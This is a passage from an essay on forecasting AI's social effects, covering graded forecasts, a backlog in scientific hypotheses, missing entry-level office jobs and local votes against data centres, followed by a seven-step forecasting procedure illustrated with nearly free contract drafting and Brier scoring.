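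Other scored forecasts are about as narrow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which about half the questions concerned benchmarks. The rest covered real but mostly direct effects, such as cyberattacks, revenue and public opinion. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster found by early March that their end-of-year prediction for the length of software tasks AI could complete was already too low.

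Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, a year of the scenario takes about eighteen months.

A critic on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65% mostly came from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the graders' own estimate, AI had sped up work only 17% as much as they had predicted. A defender of the scenario pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since passed the forecast. The November update then put AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario.

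In less than a year, the same quantity went from far behind the forecast to ahead of it. Forecasters who track a number can notice such a change within months, but nobody publishes a comparable quarterly figure for how AI changes families or local politics.

### A backlog of untested ideas

Three developments of 2026 are a harder test because they involve more than what AI can do. The first is in science. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

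For example, a hypothetical laboratory that forms 10 hypotheses a month and can test 8 adds 2 to its backlog each month. If AI doubles the hypotheses to 20 and raises the number of tests to 10, the laboratory tests more than before, but its backlog grows by 10 a month. A backlog can therefore grow without science slowing. When it does, testing limits science more than ideas do, so faster progress depends on better testing.

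Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI helps researchers less in the laboratory. Codreanu, a Google economist, told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that tasks AI may not yet be good at still limit discovery. Google employs many of the study's researchers, and some of the data comes from its Gemini chatbot, but the company is unlikely to have chosen to advertise the finding of a backlog.

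Economists had forecast this in general terms. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl published a model of AI in scientific discovery in 2024. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) cite work from that year for the point that faster work on some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks stay slow. The economists described research in old terms, as a chain of existing tasks like a production line, and this directed their attention to the slowest step.

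Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?* drew on even older cases, including the Catholic Church, which had welcomed the printing press because it expected printed Bibles to strengthen its authority. The essay argued that AI could benefit individual scientists without benefiting science as a whole. It was right that individual gains don't simply add up to a gain for science, but there is no good evidence so far that AI has slowed science overall.

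Scientists are more optimistic. In Liao and colleagues' survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, and the reason they gave most often was that it completes research tasks faster. They may be right, but that reason is a first-order effect. The respondents were also members of a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, so few were likely to think AI useless.

Some scientists doubt that research is limited mainly by tasks. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites a 2015 survey in which 69% of American scientists said that a focus on projects with quick results had too much influence on research. If funders keep that preference, AI may help scientists produce more safe projects. A forecast based on a list of tasks leaves out funders' preferences.

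### Jobs that companies never filled

The second development is a shortfall in office jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US. The report found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if employment had continued along its 2005–19 path. Most of the gap came from companies hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

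The size of the gap depends on which trend and industries a researcher chooses. In the earlier *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon compared employment in finance, information, and professional and business services with its pre-pandemic path and found it 3 million, or about 8%, lower. Levanon also attributed the gap to positions that companies never opened or refilled, but the two estimates of its size differ by a factor of two.

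AI's share is even less certain. The researchers note that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. They have some evidence that AI contributed. The share of entry-level postings was 3 to 8% below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, and almost unchanged in the economy as a whole. But technology companies use AI heavily and also hired unusually many people during the pandemic, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of AI from the end of the hiring boom.

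In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such relative decline. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports that computer science graduates face a job market as bad as in a major recession.

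Several people forecast part of this. Measures of task exposure identified the right kind of work, but they don't distinguish beginners from people with twenty years' experience. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 or 20% within one to five years. VandeHei and Allen (2025), who reported the warning in Axios under the title *A white-collar bloodbath*, described companies that would first stop opening new jobs and refilling old ones, then replace workers. So far the effect has appeared more in slow hiring than in unemployment, which fits the first stage better than the second, though Amodei's forecast period runs to 2030.

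*AI 2027* also forecast that in late 2026 the job market for junior software engineers would be in turmoil, people who could manage teams of AIs would do very well, and advisers would tell job seekers that familiarity with AI was the most important skill to list. Greathouse cites a 2026 survey in which more than a third of entry-level jobs required AI skills, nearly three times the share of the previous autumn. This was a good forecast of a social effect, made about eighteen months ahead by people who thought of AI as something like an employee.

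Describing AI in old terms worked in this case, because anyone who pictures it as a cheap junior colleague will naturally ask what happens to the people who would otherwise have had that job. A harder problem is finding experienced workers in 2040 if companies stop training beginners. Greathouse and the Burning Glass researchers both raise this problem, but it is still a forecast.

### Votes against data centres

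On 3 November 2026 American voters rejected data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, in almost every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states to restrict construction. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

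None of the units above measures this. Exposure is measured in tasks and a time horizon in hours, and the milestones for coders and researchers describe the staff of an AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor's slow adoption allows for public resistance, but they were mostly concerned with how organizations take up AI. *AI 2027* did forecast a protest by 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026, but linked it to the fear of losing jobs, while the voters complained about the buildings.

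People who followed local politics had better information. In 2025 Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers, counted $64 billion of projects that local opponents had helped block or delay in about two years. Someone who extended that trend could have expected ballot measures, though perhaps not so many defeats for the industry.

Data centres are a complement to AI, as roads were to cars, and forecasters had studied them closely as a supply of computing power. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects AI to use about 7% of American electricity in 2030, and *AI 2027* tracks data centre construction among its measures of progress. To neighbours, a data centre is a factory that uses a lot of electricity and water and employs few people once it is built. Towns have been fighting over factories for more than a century, so describing data centres as factories would have been a better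 guide to the politics than describing them as computing power.

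## How to forecast the social effects of AI in light of this record

Past forecasts about the telephone, the car, electric power and the internet suggest a procedure for forecasting the social effects of AI. It copies what the better forecasters did and adds checks against the mistakes that kept recurring. No single rule would have prevented every mistake. Researchers have tested several parts of the procedure, but nobody has tested the whole.

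1. Name the constraint that AI relaxes.
2. List what people have organized around that constraint.
3. Describe the technology in at least three ways, and note which effects appear under only one of them.
4. Ask what users will do with it, not just what its makers intend.
5. List the complements and political decisions that the effects depend on.
6. Reserve some probability for effects that nobody has listed.
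7. Choose indicators and dates, and score social effects separately from capability.

Suppose AI makes it nearly free to draft a contract, or to check one somebody else has drafted. The probabilities and prices in this example are illustrative.

### What depends on the price of a lawyer's hour

The constraint here is a trained person's time. If a lawyer charges $400 an hour and needs three hours to check a lease, a shopkeeper has to pay $1,200 to learn what it says. Many shopkeepers will sign without asking a lawyer.

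People and institutions have adapted to the price of legal work. Small companies reuse old contracts or do without written ones, and large companies write standard terms that few customers can afford to challenge. People with small claims drop them. Law firms train beginners by having them draft and check documents that clients pay for. Courts get by with limited staff partly because suing is expensive.

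H. G. Wells reasoned in this way when he estimated the size of cities from how far people could travel in an hour. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) apply similar reasoning to lawsuits in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while people who represent themselves win 30% of the time and put in effort worth $3,000. Self-representation is then the best choice for claims worth between $10,000 and about $23,000. Smaller claims aren't worth the effort, and larger ones justify a lawyer. If AI cuts the effort to $600, the range widens to between $2,000 and about $31,000. The people who start representing themselves include some who would otherwise have hired a lawyer and others who would have dropped the claim.

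American court records fit this prediction. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases. Plaintiffs without a lawyer filed 11.3% of them before the release of ChatGPT and 16.9% afterwards. The share had been almost flat for years and then rose about three percentage points a year. In contract cases it rose 3.3 points in total. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts and found that self-representation rose 6.6 points more in the ordinary cases. Neither study had data on who had used AI, so other causes may have contributed, but the timing makes AI a likely cause.

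The most serious mistake at this stage is to name the wrong constraint, as Gifford Pinchot did when he blamed steam for crowded cities. AI may make drafting contracts free long before it makes checking them free. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 test of complex legal work in which the best model fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks. As long as a person has to check the AI's work, that person's time is still a constraint.

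Experiments support using structured methods to list possible effects. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops in which 54 people listed effects an AI product might have. Some teams used a Futures Wheel, putting a development in the middle of a page and repeatedly asking what would happen next. Others imagined what one affected person would see, think and do. For a chatbot companion, both methods clearly beat unstructured discussion. But raters judged the ideas on plausibility and importance, and nobody knows yet which of the effects will happen.

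Some teams also had an AI assistant. It helped the teams discussing the companion produce 48% more ideas, and raters scored those ideas higher. For teams discussing a system that allocates donated kidneys, the assistant improved the quality of ideas very little. The risks people thought of were more often long-term and about whole systems, while the AI's were mostly about failures of the model. A forecaster who lets an AI write the list may therefore miss second-order effects in particular. Even a good list gives little idea of which effects will be large, which was also the weakness of William Ogburn's list of 150 effects of radio.

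### Several descriptions of the same tool

The table gives four possible effects of nearly free contract work, with the description that suggests each one.

| Possible effect | Description that suggests it | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| More people bring contract disputes to court without a lawyer | A book of blank legal forms | Share of contract cases filed without a lawyer |
| Small companies put more deals in writing and challenge terms they used to accept | A book of blank legal forms | Answers to a yearly survey of small companies |
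| Judges and clerks have to read far more paper for each dispute | Bulk mail, which costs the sender almost nothing | Pages filed per case |
| Law firms hire fewer beginners, so fewer lawyers gain experience | A junior lawyer who works for almost nothing | Graduates hired by large firms |

The effect on judges appears only under the description "bulk mail", and the effect on beginners only under "junior lawyer". An effect that appears under only one description needs a second look, because forecasters using the others may have missed it, or those using that one may have predicted it wrongly. Ogburn made the second kind of mistake when he expected aeroplanes to reduce births because he thought of them as family cars.

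In the digital camera experiments, the first comparison that students saw influenced what they expected, which is a reason not to rely on a single comparison. But no experiment shows that using three descriptions improves forecasts of social change. The nearest established practice is scenario planning, in which an organization writes several stories about the future and prepares for each. According to *Polyscene* (2026), the evidence that this reduces tunnel vision is mixed. The same initial assumption can shape every story.

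Having a language model write the descriptions may make this worse. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) compared human economic forecasters with a panel of personas played by an AI model. The personas were about as accurate as the people, but the spread of their forecasts was only about a hundredth as large, so asking a model to play ten experts may produce only one opinion.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the largest American law firms increased their revenue by 13% in 2025, although the hours they billed barely changed. A forecaster who thought of AI only as a cheap junior lawyer would probably have missed this, because cheaper expertise might be expected to lower fees. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clients who care about price move routine work to cheaper firms, which lets the most expensive firms charge the remaining, less price-sensitive clients more. Much of this shift began before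 AI, however, so it is only weak evidence about AI's effects.

### What users will do

Telephone companies misjudged household calls because they planned for the calls they wanted customers to make. Scholarship on AI and the law was similarly narrow. Cohen-Sasson notes that most of it was about lawyers and courts, and that few researchers had asked what people without lawyers would do with a chatbot.

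The same thing is happening outside the courts. TechRadar's *"Everyone's got a free lawyer"* describes British public bodies struggling with complaints that AI has made easier to write.

Predicting what people will try with a new technology is easier than predicting what they will gain from it. Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI-written text in complaints that people had filed without a lawyer. The complaints with these signs cited more legal authorities than the others but won no more often, and courts dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the rest. The prediction that AI would bring more people to court was right, but so far there is no support, at least in the federal courts, for the prediction that it would help them win.

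Early users are also an unreliable guide to later ones. The flagged complaints came disproportionately from first-time filers, who may learn from a dismissal or never file again.

### Permission from clients and judges

Even if AI makes contracts nearly free, someone has to be responsible for mistakes, confidential documents need a secure place to go, and clients have to agree to its use. Zhang and colleagues point out that companies may forbid their outside lawyers to use AI, and they assume in their model that a client worries more as the amount at stake rises. If that is right, people will use AI for shop leases long before they use it for large mergers.

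Judges and legislators will make other decisions. In October 2026 Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026). A court could limit the length of filings, charge more for them, or use AI to sort them. Each choice would lead to a different number of people in court without a lawyer, so each needs its own forecast.

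Forecasters can use conditional questions to account for how institutions might respond. For example, they can give one probability that more people will represent themselves if courts limit the length of filings, and another if courts don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends conditional questions because decision-makers have made little use of forecasts that don't indicate how their own choices would change the outcome.

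Answers to conditional questions can still mislead people who treat them as advice. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to the company's forecasting software, distinguishes what will happen if a condition holds from what an action would cause. For example, courts already overwhelmed with filings are the most likely to limit them, so a forecaster may correctly expect more filings in the courts that have limits, even though the limits reduce filings. Forecasters also can't use conditional questions to predict who will win a political fight, such as the one over American streets in the 1920s.

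### Room for effects nobody has listed

In the fault-tree experiment, people who saw a short list of causes assigned far too little probability to "other". Forecasters who write their own lists probably do the same, so they should set aside some probability for a large effect that isn't on the list, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

A method ecologists use to count fish could give a rough estimate of how many effects forecasters have missed. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Suppose two people separately list 12 and 10 effects of nearly free contracts, and 6 effects appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The lists contain 16 different effects, so about 4 are missing.

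The estimate is too low if both people tend to miss the same things, because their lists then overlap more than independent lists would. Two AI models would be a poor pair for the same reason. In *CruxBench* (2026), Dai, Piao and colleagues had eight models write questions about coming events and found that different models often wrote very similar ones. The method also counts a trivial omission the same as a serious one.

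AI may be more useful for estimating the size of an effect that someone has already thought of. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the published plans of economic experiments and asked how large the effects would be. The models did much better than a forecast of no effect. The ranges they gave were about as reliable as intended, and wider for effects that were harder to predict. But the economists had already chosen what to measure, so the ranges don't account for effects nobody thought of. An experiment on a few hundred people also misses effects that appear only when everyone has the tool, such as overloaded courts.

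### Three probabilities and a score

A forecast of AI's effect on people starting their careers needs an event and a date, such as "in 2030 the hundred largest American law firms hire at least 30% fewer graduates than in 2025, because of AI".

- **Capability:** by 2028 AI drafts and checks routine contracts as reliably as a lawyer in their second year. The probability is 0.8.
- **Adoption:** if so, by 2029 most clients of large firms allow AI on routine contracts. The probability is 0.6.
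- **Effect:** if both have happened, firms cut graduate hiring by at least 30%. The probability is 0.4.

Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.19, so the whole chain has about one chance in five, even though each step is more likely than not or close to it. Joseph Coates's six steps from television to divorce included no such calculation.

The 0.19 covers only a fall in hiring through this AI route. Firms might also cut hiring in a recession. If there is a 5% chance of that when the AI route fails, the probability that hiring falls is about 0.23. A forecaster has to say whether to score the claim that hiring falls because of AI or the claim that it falls for any reason. The second claim is easier to check.

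The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If all three steps happen, the forecast of 0.19 scores (0.19 − 1)², or about 0.66. If any step doesn't happen, it scores 0.19², or about 0.04.

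One score is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so scorers average many of them. If someone gives ten separate effects a 19% chance each and two of them happen, the average score is 0.16. Ruling out all ten would have scored 0.20, and giving each a 50% chance would have scored 0.25.

Scores are comparable only on the same questions. On one benchmark, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives scores of 0.111 for the median forecast of superforecasters and 0.145 for that of the public. Forecasters should also compare their accuracy with that of a simple rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 resolved questions from its 2022 tournament on global risks. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat the rules that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved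 accuracy considerably. For graduate hiring, the no-change forecast would be that firms hire as many graduates in 2030 as in 2025.

Scoring the whole chain at once can hide a poor social forecast. Suppose AI becomes reliable and clients allow it, but law firms keep hiring. The chain scores an excellent 0.04. Scored separately, the capability forecast gets 0.04, but the adoption and effect forecasts each get 0.16. If AI never becomes reliable, the chain again scores 0.04, but that score doesn't show whether the forecaster understood law firms.

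For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues ran a large survey of economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and members of the public about the American economy. The experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast it would arrive. Disagreement about capabilities accounts for 5.2% of the variation, according to a figure quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Much of AI forecasting is about predicting capabilities, but a good record at that may not help settle what these experts disagree about.

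### Choosing indicators

A forecast for 2030 is more useful if early signs of it can be checked in 2027. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* cites a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to combine scenarios with forecasts. For each scenario, forecasters write a group of short-range questions whose answers would indicate early on whether that scenario was becoming more likely.

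Good questions of this kind are hard to find. In an early test, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people and turned their answers into 75 questions about risks from AI. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their view of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. By their estimates, among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting websites. This result rests on only eight people's estimates of their own future reactions, and the method took a great deal of work.

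Dai and colleagues tested whether language models could do the work more cheaply. They gave each model a question from a prediction market, where people bet on events, and had it write a smaller question that would be answered within a month. They then measured how far the market price moved when the answer came. Only three of the eight models wrote questions that did better than picking a moment at random, and the best model captured about an eighth of the largest price movement available in hindsight. The more capable models in the test wrote better questions, and newer models have since replaced those three, so current ones should do better.

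The wording of a question mattered a great deal. When the main question was whether anyone would return jewels stolen from the Louvre, one model asked whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another asked whether they would arrest and *charge* one. The market price changed in response to the arrests, four days before the charges, so the second question was almost useless. In the contracts example, "firms announce a cut in graduate hiring" would similarly give earlier warning than "the number of new lawyers falls".

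An indicator can also fail because nobody can measure it reliably. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a November 2026 study that looked for AI-written text in complaints to American county courts. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their detectors on filings that cited invented cases, which only a careless user of AI would submit. They estimated that more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026 showed signs of AI. A forecaster who had chosen "share of complaints written with AI" without naming a method could have claimed almost any result. Whether the plaintiff had a lawyer is a better indicator, because clerks record it.

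### Too vague to score

Some questions about the social effects of AI are too vague for forecasts to be scored clearly. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, has asked its standing panel about AI's overall impact on human society by 2040, and recently repeated the question to see how opinions had changed (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The answers show what experts believe, but judges in 2040 could argue for years about who was right.

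*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests recasting broad questions as measurable outcomes over fixed periods. "Will AI make the law fairer?" could become "How often will people without lawyers win contract cases in 2030?" The second question can be scored, but it misses other gains, such as when a clear contract keeps someone out of court. Asking several narrow questions, and recording beforehand why they were chosen, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

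Another suggestion is to let AI judge forecasts long before the outcome is known. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), a paper on investment decisions, warns that AI judges reward longer and more confident writing whether or not the reasoning is sound. That would favour the kind of bold social forecast that has done badly in the past. AI judges are better at deciding what happened once there is evidence. On Polymarket, a prediction market, models agreed closely with the final rulings on disputed questions, but they couldn't tell from the wording which questions people would dispute (*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026)). Forecasters should therefore agree beforehand on who will decide unclear cases.

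### Too uncertain to act on

A precise forecast can still be hard to act on. If it gives an effect a 19% chance, a court must either hire another judge or not, and the estimate might reasonably have been 10% or 30%. Long-range forecasts are even harder to use. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that rival views of AI's long-term future depend on assumptions that nobody can prove, such as whether innovation will speed up or stall. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relation to their views on long-range risks, so we can't yet use short-range accuracy to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

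David Collingridge gave the best reply, that people who can easily change course need less foresight. A court could limit the length of filings for one year in two districts, compare them with similar districts, and drop the rule if it kept out people with good claims. This trial makes sense whether the chance of a surge in filings is 10% or 30%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar cycle for AI in general, in which researchers monitor usage, run field tests and update their forecasts with the results.

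Monitoring also takes foresight, because someone has to start counting before the change happens. Cohen-Sasson could measure the rise in self-representation only because federal courts had recorded for years whether plaintiffs had lawyers. Nobody seems to keep a comparable record of how often small companies challenge a contract. Records of AI use also leave out non-users, whom the *Singapore Consensus* puts at about 6.8 billion people. AI may still affect them, for example when a tenant who has never used a chatbot has to sign a lease that one wrote.

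Monitoring also works badly for effects that appear late and are hard to reverse. If firms stop hiring beginners in 2027, their work may not suffer for years, because they still have their experienced lawyers. By the time the shortage shows in 2037, no policy can quickly produce lawyers with ten years' experience. To prevent this, a firm or a bar association would have to act on the 19% chance now, for example by paying for some training that clients no longer fund. If the shortage would cost a firm $10 million and training would prevent it, a 19% chance justifies spending up to $1.9 million.
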